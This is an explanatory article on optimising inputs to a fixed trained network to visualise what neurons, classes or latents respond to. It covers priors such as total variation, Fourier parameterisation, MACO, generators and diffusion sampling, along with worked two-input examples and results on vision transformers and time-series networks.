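# Optimising inputs to see what a trained neural network has learnt

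## What does it mean to optimise an input while the network stays fixed?

Input optimisation is a way of studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks part of the network, such as a single neuron or an output, and changes an input step by step until that part gives a chosen response, while keeping the network fixed. The researcher hopes the optimised input, which may be an image, time series or text, shows what that part responds to.

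The technique has several names. Activation maximisation makes a chosen activation as large as possible. Inverse optimisation, a name from work on time series such as the visualisation tool TSViz, makes the network's output match a chosen value or label. Researchers call the technique feature visualisation when they use the results to show what a part of the network responds to.

The approach is modelled on neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the methods up to that year, opens with this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to find the right stimulus by trial and error, but someone with a trained network can compute one because they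 can inspect every connection in it.

### What moves and what stays put

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object). Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result, which is called its activation. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights, which here include the constant that each neuron adds to its sum.

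Training adjusts a network's weights while the data stay fixed. The network receives an example with a known answer, and a loss, which is a single number, measures how far the output is from that answer. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates in one pass from the output back towards the input. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next example.

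Backpropagation can continue past the weights to the input, where it gives the rate of change with respect to each number in the input. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 784 rates. Input optimisation uses these rates to change the input and ignores the rates for the weights, which stay fixed. The calculation doesn't need training data, which is useful when the network's developer has not released any.

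### Two objectives

Write x for the input and a(x) for the activation under study. Activation maximisation looks for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty on inputs that the researcher wants to avoid and λ sets its strength. Starting from some first input, often random noise, each step follows the gradient uphill:

x ← x + ε ( ∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

The step size ε is chosen by trial and error. The run ends when the activation passes a threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

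Inverse optimisation starts from a wanted output y* instead. With f(x) for the network's actual output and L for a loss, usually the squared error ‖f(x) − y*‖², it looks for

x* = arg min L( f(x), y* )

and each step goes downhill:

x ← x − ε ∂L/∂x

*The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of the neural-network simulator SNNS, describes this as a step-by-step procedure. It starts by applying a uniform pattern to the input units and running the network forwards. It then subtracts the target output from the actual output, propagates the difference backwards without changing any weights, and moves the input against the resulting gradient. The forward pass, backward pass and input update repeat until the output is within a preset distance of the target.

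Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, treat maximising an activation and matching an output as forms of one problem, inverting the function the network computes. An activation may keep rising as long as the input can grow, so maximisation needs a penalty or a limit to have a solution. Matching is complete when the output reaches its target, though many inputs may produce that output.

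### An example with two numbers

The smallest network that shows this has one neuron, two inputs and no nonlinearity. If its weights are w = (3, 4), its activation for an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

Maximising w·x by itself never finishes, because the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and x grows without limit. Subtracting half the squared length of x gives the score w·x − 0.5‖x‖². Its gradient is w − x, which is zero only at x = (3, 4), where the score is 12.5. With a step size of 0.1, a run from (0, 0) goes to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.57, 0.76), covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. A run from (2, −1) also converges to (3, 4).

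Here the optimised input equals the weights, so it clearly shows what this neuron responds to. Its length, however, depends on the penalty. Doubling the penalty moves the peak to (1.5, 2), which preserves only the 3 to 4 ratio that comes from the neuron.

If the goal is now w·x = 10, the squared error is (w·x − 10)² and its gradient is 2(w·x − 10)w. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves first to (0.6, 0.8), where the output is 5, and then to (0.9, 1.2), where it is 7.5. The gap between the output and 10 halves at every step, and the input converges to (1.2, 1.6). Starting from (2, −1), where the output is 2, it converges to (2.96, 0.28).

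Both answers are correct: 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and 3 × 2.96 + 4 × 0.28 = 10. Every other point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, such as (−2, 4), is also correct. The start determines which one descent reaches. The gradient always lies along (3, 4), so descent can move the input only along that direction. Moving along (4, −3) leaves the output unchanged, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so descent neither adds to nor removes whatever part of the start lies in that direction. The start (2, −1) has a component of 0.44 × (4, −3), and the answer (2.96, 0.28) has the same component. That part of the answer comes from the starting point, not from anything the neuron has learnt.

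Mathematicians call the set of such ineffective directions the null space. In *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, Rossen (1990) showed that for a network with one hidden layer (one layer between input and output), adding any vector from the null space of the first layer's weights to an input that gives the wanted output leaves that output unchanged. He also derived a formula for the one such input with no null-space part, which in the example above is (1.2, 1.6). The null space grows with the size of the input. For a linear map from 784 pixels to ten outputs, there are at least 774 independent directions in which changing the input has no effect on the output.

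Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, complained that gradient descent therefore finds only "random inversions", which the user cannot control. Their method makes the wanted output a strict constraint and lets the user specify which qualifying input to return, such as the one with the smallest or largest value in a given position, or the one nearest to a reference input. In the two-number case, with both inputs confined to the range from 0 to 3, the qualifying input with the smallest x₁ is (0, 2.5) and the one with the largest is (3, 0.25). Together they show how far x₁ can vary while the output stays the same, which a single optimised input cannot show. Lu and colleagues concede that their method needs more memory and time than plain descent, and that available software might not solve the general form of the problem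 efficiently.

They also objected to a simpler way of steering the result, which is to add a penalty for distance from a reference input to the squared error. Unless the reference already gives the wanted output, minimising the sum accepts some error in the output in exchange for staying closer to the reference. In the small example, minimising (w·x − 10)² + ‖x‖² gives an output of about 9.6 instead of 10. A miss of that size would matter for setting a controller, but hardly matters for a picture that someone is going to look at.

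In a network with several layers, activations are nonlinear functions of the input and may have several separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs whichever peak lies uphill from the starting input, so a penalty that guaranteed a single answer for the lone neuron no longer does.

### What can serve as the target

The target is whatever response the researcher decides to optimise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list most of the usual choices for image networks:

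- a neuron at one position in the image;
- a channel, which is the set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position;
- a whole layer, by way of the sum of its squared activations;
- a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer;
- the score of a class at the output, before or after the network converts its scores into probabilities.

The target can also be a latent, which is one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many parts, each of which is rarely active. In inverse optimisation, the target may be the complete output, such as a forecast value.

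Maximising a class's probability is different from maximising its score. A classifier converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise while its score stays the same. With two classes at scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to −2, that probability rises to 0.98, although the image looks no more like the first class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the raw score for this reason, and reported that images made from the probability were not visually prominent. *Feature Visualization* also reports that raw scores give better images, but leaves the reason open, since optimising through softmax may simply be harder.

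An image that maximises a class's raw score shows what drives that output, but may not show what distinguishes the class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises the hartebeest score is likely to produce a high impala score too, sometimes an even higher one, because the animals look alike. The probability is a better target for showing what distinguishes the hartebeest, provided that something else keeps the image recognisable.

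### From network inversion to DeepDream

The idea is about as old as the popular use of backpropagation. In *Re: Network Inversion*, a newsgroup post with a short history of the subject, Linden (1992) wrote that the earliest publication he had found was *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986). Williams sent the error back to the input units and adjusted their activations instead of the weights. He used this method on a version of NETtalk, a network that turned written text into speech sounds, to try to spell words from their pronunciation.

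Others developed the same method independently. Lewis's *Creation By Refinement* (1988) had an artistic purpose. It trains a network to recognise a class of patterns, then uses gradient descent to refine a haphazard "creation" into a new member of the class. Linden and Kindermann's *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* (1989) proposed inversion as a tool for examining networks, and noted that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point. They also saw a use for it in testing reliability. Linden's post explains that inversion readily produces counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes, which a person can label and add to the training set to shift the boundary. Much of the other work in his list concerns control, where the input is an action and the desired output is the state that a robot arm or a balanced pole should reach. In 1990 Thrun and Linden extended the method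 to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, by unfolding the steps into layers.

Researchers then turned from a network's outputs to the neurons inside it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used two kinds of network that learn without labels, trained either on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits or on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 pixels square. For a unit in the second or third layer, they began with random pixels, took steps along the gradient of the unit's activation, and rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images. Like the penalty, this rescaling stopped the input from growing without limit.

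Erhan and colleagues expected different starts to end in different places, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly nonlinear function of the input. They tried nine random starts per unit, but most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak activations. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and the responses suggested that most patterns were specific to the unit they came from. On somewhat larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple data. Photographs are much larger and more varied, so the agreement between the nine starts gives little reason to trust a single run on a modern image network.

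Simonyan and colleagues took the method to photographs. Their network had learnt to sort images into 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled examples, and the labels removed a difficulty that earlier work on unlabelled data had faced, since everyone knew in advance which output stood for which class. They maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I. This is the two-number example with a deep network in place of w·x. They started from an image of zeros, which for their centred data meant the average training image, and added that average back at the end. The pictures contain recognisable parts of the class, with different aspects of its appearance combined in a single image.

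The method reached the general public in June 2015, when *Inceptionism*, a post by three Google employees (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), showed images of bananas and other objects made by optimising random noise. They wrote that this worked poorly on its own, but that the images became recognisable once they added a prior that made neighbouring pixels vary together. In one well-known set, images optimised for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is a good guess, but they don't report checking the photographs.

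The pictures that gave DeepDream its name began as photographs, which were then changed to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responded to. The method maximises the squared activations in the list of targets. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so neurons that are already strongly active have the most influence on the image, and each step makes them more active still. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird turns into a detailed bird. Enhancing lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while enhancing higher layers produced whole objects. The starting image also influenced the result, this time to the artists' advantage. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The code, released on 1 July as *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), let anyone supply an image and choose the layer to enhance and the number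 of steps.

### Three neighbouring methods

Dataset search runs many natural inputs through the network and keeps the maximally activating examples, those that activate the target more than nearly all the others. These examples are realistic, but they leave it unclear which part of the image matters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the branch.

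A saliency map uses the same gradient as input optimisation but does not use it to change the input. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score once for a given photograph and displayed its size at each pixel, to show where a small change would affect the score most. They introduced their saliency maps in the same paper as their class images.

Almost the same procedure produces adversarial examples, except that the attacker starts with a real image and looks for a change too small for a person to notice that will make the network label the image differently. For example, the network might label a picture of a school bus "ostrich".

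## Why does plain optimisation produce noise, and what makes the result recognisable?

Without a prior, gradient ascent on the pixels of a photograph-sized image usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. CaffeNet classifies the resulting image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

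### Where the noise comes from

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up its broad shapes and shading, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. The static consists mostly of high frequencies, unlike photographs, which consist mostly of low ones.

The noise comes partly from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. They shrink the image as they process it, either by skipping positions or by pooling, which reduces each small block to one value. Some pixels therefore influence the later calculations more than their neighbours, and the gradient at the input has a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* identifies these operations as an important source of the noise but describes the explanation as incomplete.

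There are also far more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, about one wave in sixteen has a frequency below a quarter of the maximum in both directions. If the gradient were equally large for every wave, most of each step would change fine detail.

Trained networks are known to be sensitive to small high-frequency changes, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The effects of many such changes can add up. If a slight adjustment to one pixel raises an activation by 0.001, similar adjustments to 50,000 pixels could raise it by 50. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that noisy patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples,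 which supports this explanation.

The noise is a correct solution to the problem as stated, which is to find the array of pixels that excites the target most. Hardly any arrays of pixels look like photographs, so there is little reason to expect the best one to. Researchers usually want to know how the target behaves on inputs the network will receive in practice, so they add a prior that favours such inputs.

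### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The simplest prior is the penalty on squared length that Simonyan and colleagues used. With R(x) = ½‖x‖², each step becomes

x ← (1 − ελ)x + ε ∂a/∂x

so the image shrinks slightly towards zero before the gradient changes it. This prevents extreme pixel values but treats every frequency alike. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same squared length as a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1, although the first is a clean edge and the second is the start of a checkerboard.

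Total variation distinguishes them. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| )

The edge scores 1 and the checkerboard scores 3, so using TV(x) as the penalty R(x) favours the edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this penalty to the field in 2015, and researchers still use it. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses this formula to reconstruct images from a network's internal representation, starting at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarging them in stages to 224 by 224. *SALVE* (2025) combines it with a squared-length penalty to visualise the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

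Blurring has a similar effect without a penalty term. If r is a blur, the step is

x ← r(x) + ε ∂a/∂x

Blurring weakens each wave by an amount that grows with its frequency, so it acts like a squared-length penalty that weighs more heavily on finer waves. The operation r need not have a gradient, so there are more operations to choose from. But total variation and blurring both suppress real edges along with the noise, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. Others blur the gradient instead of the image, which slows the growth of fine detail but still lets it form where the gradient keeps adding it.

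Random transformations work differently. At each step the researcher draws a small random shift, rotation or change of scale, τ, and applies it before measuring the activation:

x ← x + ε ∂a(τ(x))/∂x

Randomly transforming the input at each step maximises, over many steps, the average activation across the transformations. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 4 on the matching pattern. Shifting that pattern by one pixel turns it into (−1, 1, −1, 1), which gives −4, so the average over the two positions is zero. A shape that changes gradually over ten pixels loses very little activation from the same shift.

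Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 optimisation steps. Each step pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, changes its scale by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. These values come from experience rather than theory, and deeper networks tend to need more and larger transformations.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

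The same images also relied on a change in what the steps adjust. Instead of the pixels, the optimiser adjusts a list z of wave strengths, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and w is larger for lower frequencies. If g is the gradient for one wave in the image, a plain gradient step changes its entry in z by εwg, so the wave itself changes by εw²g. With w = 1 for a coarse wave and w = 0.1 for a fine one, the same gradient changes the fine wave one hundredth as much.

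Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* therefore measures their correlations in the training images and optimises uncorrelated colour coordinates.

This method changes the route of the ascent, and therefore the peak it is likely to reach, without adding a penalty. As long as every entry of w is above zero, z can still produce any image, and the image with the highest activation is the same as before. It is hard to tell whether the method only speeds up the search. The images keep improving as the number of steps grows, which suggests that the runs stop before they converge, but they also contain less noise when no other prior is present.

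Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, achieve a similar effect by building an image from layers of different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

The method enlarges images P_r, each r by r pixels with r running from 1 to 224, to full size and adds them together. When one coarse pixel covers four fine ones, its gradient is the sum of theirs. Gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 add up to 4, while 1, −1, 1, −1 cancel, so coherent changes grow faster than checkerboards. Fort and Whitaker used this method to match images to text with several CLIP models, which score how well a picture fits a description. In an example image, the power of the waves fell with the square of their frequency, as it does in photographs, although the method used no trained generator. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same construction at 448 by 448 pixels, with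 random shifts and noise, to discourage patterns that exploit the quirks of one model.

### Searching through a trained image generator

All these methods improve an image locally but do little for its overall structure. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper scattered across it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learnt only local clues, such as shiny green skin, or that it may be easier for optimisation to add another piece than to assemble a whole pepper from separate pixel changes.

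A generator network offers a way around the second problem. It turns a short code h into an image G(h), and the researcher optimises the code:

h* = arg max [ a(G(h)) − λR(h) ]

The gradient passes back through the target network to the image, then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. In DGN-AM, a method that Nguyen and others published in 2016, the code has 4,096 numbers, compared with 154,587 for a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels. They trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from activations inside CaffeNet, and also to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Each change to the code alters many pixels together in ways typical of photographs.

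The resulting images have natural colours and show whole objects, but they lack variety and tend to resemble the nine photographs that activate the target most. A successor, PPGN, improved the variety by adding random noise at each step and learning which codes are realistic.

More recent methods use text-to-image generators. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) optimises a prompt for Stable Diffusion to maximise either the activation of an inner neuron or the log probability of a class. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that this restricts the search to images that a prompt can produce. Many latents respond to visual details that are hard to put into words, so even the best prompt may miss those details.

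### The probabilistic reading

The various priors look like a collection of tricks, but probability theory gives them a common form. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and p(y|x) the probability that the network assigns to class y for that image. Maximising

log p(y|x) + log p(x)

finds the most probable image given the class. The first term is the target's response and the second is the prior. Nguyen and colleagues write the corresponding update as

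x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

where the random noise encourages variety. Plain ascent is the case with ε₂ and the noise set to zero, which amounts to assuming that all images are equally probable. A squared-length penalty assumes that pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution, since the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of ‖x‖². An image drawn at random from that distribution is itself static, which explains why the penalty cannot remove static. Total variation assumes that p(x) is proportional to exp(−λTV(x)), and a generator gives weight only to images it can draw. Smoothness penalties on time series and fluency penalties on text fit the same formula.

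On this reading, the logarithm of the class probability is also a better target than the probability itself. The probability's gradient is the logarithm's gradient multiplied by the probability, so for a class at 0.001 the steps are about a thousand times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these small steps may explain the poor images that Simonyan and colleagues got by optimising probabilities.

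However, the most probable image need not be a typical one. Zhou and colleagues propose describing a target by a whole distribution of images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here s(x) is the target's activation and β sets its weight. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

If natural inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, then q for the neuron with weights (3, 4) is the same distribution moved to (3, 4). Its centre is the input that ascent found under the penalty 0.5‖x‖². Unlike that single input, q also shows how much inputs can vary around the centre, including in the direction (4, −3), which doesn't change the neuron's output.

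In two dimensions, the centre of a Gaussian distribution represents its samples fairly well. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, and nearly all samples from a Gaussian with that many dimensions lie about 388 standard deviations from the centre. The most probable image is a uniform grey, but practically every sample looks like static. Zhou and colleagues argue that an optimised input can likewise be an extreme stimulus that does not represent the images the target responds to.

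The paper's method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from q instead. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the target's activation on that prediction, and moves the unfinished image in the direction of the gradient.

### MACO fixes the frequencies in advance

Hand-designed priors failed on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, even though w boosts low ones. Fel and colleagues had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

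Their alternative is MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. Every wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}) ) ) ]

E_τ is the average over random transformations. Since r never changes, high-frequency energy cannot build up however long the run lasts, and there is no penalty strength to tune. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because psychophysical experiments suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They needed only 256 steps and two kinds of transformation, adding noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image. They also averaged the pixel gradients over the run to find the regions that mattered most, and made the rest transparent.

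MACO was tested on 500 classes for each of three networks, against the Fourier method and ascent on pixels, both of which used the same ten transformations. On the standard vision transformer, the distance between the optimised images and real images of the same class, measured in the network's activations, was 1,097 for MACO, 1,817 for the Fourier method and 1,920 for pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of images with a set of photographs, improved much less, from 258 for the Fourier method to 242 for MACO.

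Fel and colleagues also tested the images on six other classifiers, a useful check because noise that exploits one network should have little effect on another. Depending on the classifier, 48% to 84% of MACO's transformer images were labelled correctly, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier images. In addition, 174 participants predicted the networks' responses more accurately with MACO's images than with Fourier images.

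The more natural-looking images, which people find easier to read, activated the target less strongly. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the complete method reached a class score of 5.1 with an FID of 211. Removing the transparency, cropping and noise raised the score to 11.7, but the images looked less natural, with an FID of 325.

### Vision transformers since 2025

A retest has been less favourable to MACO. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran it on two large vision transformers and three convolutional networks. They measured how often the target network assigned an optimised image to the intended class, and how often CLIP did. The results for the transformers, in per cent, were:

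| Network | Images | Target network correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-16 | photographs | – | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| ViT-L-32 | photographs | – | 65.8 |

MACO beat the Fourier method on both measures for the transformers, but most of its images failed even on the network they were optimised for. Its FID was worse than the Fourier method's on three of the five networks. The comparison may understate what MACO can do, because Görgün and colleagues were promoting a competing method and ran MACO at 224 pixels rather than the 512 used by Fel and colleagues. Still, the failures are too frequent to consider the problem solved for transformers.

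Their own method, VITAL, does not maximise the target at all. It takes a set of reference photographs, which for a class is a random selection from that class, and makes the optimised image produce similar activations. For each channel in a few layers, it sorts the activations from the optimised image and from the references, then minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (z_(i) − z′_(i))²

where z_(i) and z′_(i) are the i-th smallest activations in each. An image covered with copies of the same eye would have too many high values in an eye-detecting channel, so the loss discourages repetition. For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target.

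In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's pictures were much easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. This is partly to be expected, because VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the right class. Its images may therefore reproduce features those photographs share even if the class output does not depend on them. The relevance weights address this problem for inner neurons, but the standard method for classes does not use them.

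Zhu and Cangelosi compared three convolutional networks with the transformer ViT-B/16, using the Fourier method and 1,000 steps throughout. The transformer's class images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. Images for its first two layers showed fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image. They attribute the difference to attention, which lets distant patches exchange information. But Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method breaks down on transformers, so some of the diffuseness may come from the optimisation.

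Optimised images also remain extreme in the responses they produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised still images for seven brain regions, using a model that predicts human brain activity from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer. The patterns grew larger and more complex from early to later visual areas, as neuroscience would predict. But the images for a face-selective region raised its predicted response about four times as much as a natural photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent regard these images as adversarial super-stimuli rather than standard examples.

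The available evidence on sampling instead of maximising comes from a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises prompts, on 100 randomly chosen latents at similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters did not know what the latents responded to, so the scores measure how readable the images were, not whether the raters understood the latents correctly. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

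### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

A small change to the two-number example shows what the prior and the neuron each contribute. Suppose that natural inputs cluster around (2, −1) instead of zero, and the penalty is half the squared distance from that point. The best input is then (5, 3), the sum of (2, −1) from the prior and (3, 4) from the neuron's weights. Changes along (4, −3) do not affect the activation, so the answer keeps the prior's value in that direction. For a linear neuron with 150,528 inputs, all but one of the independent directions are like this. A strong prior fills them with whatever is typical of photographs, and a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture which parts came from the prior.

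Fel and colleagues therefore excluded generators from their comparison. Suppose ascent on pixels gives scattered pieces of a bell pepper and a generator gives a single whole one. The network may have learnt what a whole pepper looks like, or the generator may have supplied the whole. Dataset search, the limiting case of a strong prior, leaves a similar ambiguity. A prior that favours natural-looking images can also hide what a researcher most needs to find. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own prior may miss unnatural patterns the model relies on, and Fel and colleagues make a similar point about spurious features.

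However, a picture that nobody can interpret explains very little, and some evidence suggests that generators do convey what the target network has learnt. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs with their colour channels swapped. DGN-AM's generator had learnt from normal photographs, yet the images it produced for this network had the swapped colours. The test is convincing because the experimenters knew that the swapped colours were in the network's training data but not in the generator's. It only shows that generators convey colour, though, and they may still complete shapes themselves.

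They also used the method on a network that writes captions. When they optimised images for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. They used the generated images to form a hypothesis and a natural input to confirm it, and a biased prior is tolerable for that purpose. Someone looking for unexpected sensitivities has more reason to start with a weak prior and accept uglier pictures. Where it is practical to run both, features that appear under both priors are less likely to come from the prior.

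### Altering a representation and reconstructing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do without a search over pixels. Their method, RecSAEI, starts with a real image and asks how it would look if one latent were more or less active. A vision transformer converts the image into a representation h for each patch, and a sparse autoencoder splits h into latents. If latent k has activation z_k and direction w_k, the altered representation is

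h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Setting γ to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, a larger value strengthens the latent, and a smaller one weakens it. RecSAEI adds only this difference to the original h, which keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. It alters just the patches that account for most of the latent's activation, passes them through the transformer's last layer, and uses a separately trained decoder to turn the output back into an image.

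In one case, the examples that most strongly activated a latent were birds with pale tail feathers, but the latent could equally have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail bright white, which suggests that it represented the tail's colour.

To test this more widely, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two unseen images would activate a latent more. They used 1,000 latents for each combination of four datasets and two vision models. On a dataset of North American birds with DINOv3, accuracy was 66.3% with maximally activating examples alone. Adding images that barely activated the latent raised it to 73.0%, and then adding reconstructions raised it to 74.8%. The reconstructions helped in seven of the eight combinations, usually by one or two points. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, a collection of everyday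 objects and animals, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The barely activating images thus contributed more than the reconstructions.

The method also covers latents in the transformer's summary of the whole image, which the decoder cannot use directly. Gu and colleagues first tried to strengthen these latents by moving the patches along the raw gradient, but the reconstructed images collapsed at a low strength, much as images do under unconstrained ascent on pixels. When they instead combined the directions of the patch latents that most influenced the target, they could make stronger changes before the response declined.

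Control over the latents is still imperfect, with patch latents changing in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases and whole-image latents in 87.0%. The decoder is also a learned prior, so like other learned priors it can add typical content. Comparing two reconstructions of the same photograph reduces that risk because much of what the decoder adds will appear in both, but content that usually accompanies the latent's feature in photographs could still appear with it. RecSAEI starts from a real image and changes one latent, so it shows what that latent does near natural inputs and is unlikely to find the strange patterns that unconstrained ascent produces.

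## Does an optimised input show the main modes of variation a network has learnt?

*TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for inspecting convolutional networks that work on time series. The researchers claim that inverse optimisation of an input reveals the "main sources of variation learnt by the network". They turned to this method because they considered saliency maps too unstable. If the claim holds, someone could find out what a forecaster or fault detector relies on without seeing its training data.

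Their first experiment used a network that labels sequences as normal or anomalous. Each sequence has 50 time steps, with a reading for pressure, temperature and torque at each step. Siddiqui and colleagues generated 60,000 sequences and inserted isolated abnormal readings (point anomalies) into some of them, but never into the pressure channel. After training the network, they drew a random sequence from a standard normal distribution, and the network gave it an anomaly probability of 8.34%. They then optimised this sequence towards the anomalous label with 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, which raised the probability to 99.88%. The sequence had gained point anomalies like those in the training data, but its pressure channel had hardly changed.

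The pressure channel makes this a useful check because the experimenters knew the right answer beforehand, as researchers do when they test whether optimisation recovers a known climate pattern. If a network ignores pressure, the gradient with respect to pressure is close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes that channel.

The second network forecasts internet traffic. One input channel holds 50 steps of traffic, and the other holds its first-order derivative, the change from one step to the next. Inverse optimisation moved the forecast from −0.499 to −0.957, mainly by altering the derivative. Yet the derivative had seemed hardly to matter in the saliency maps, and most of the network's filters responded to the traffic itself.

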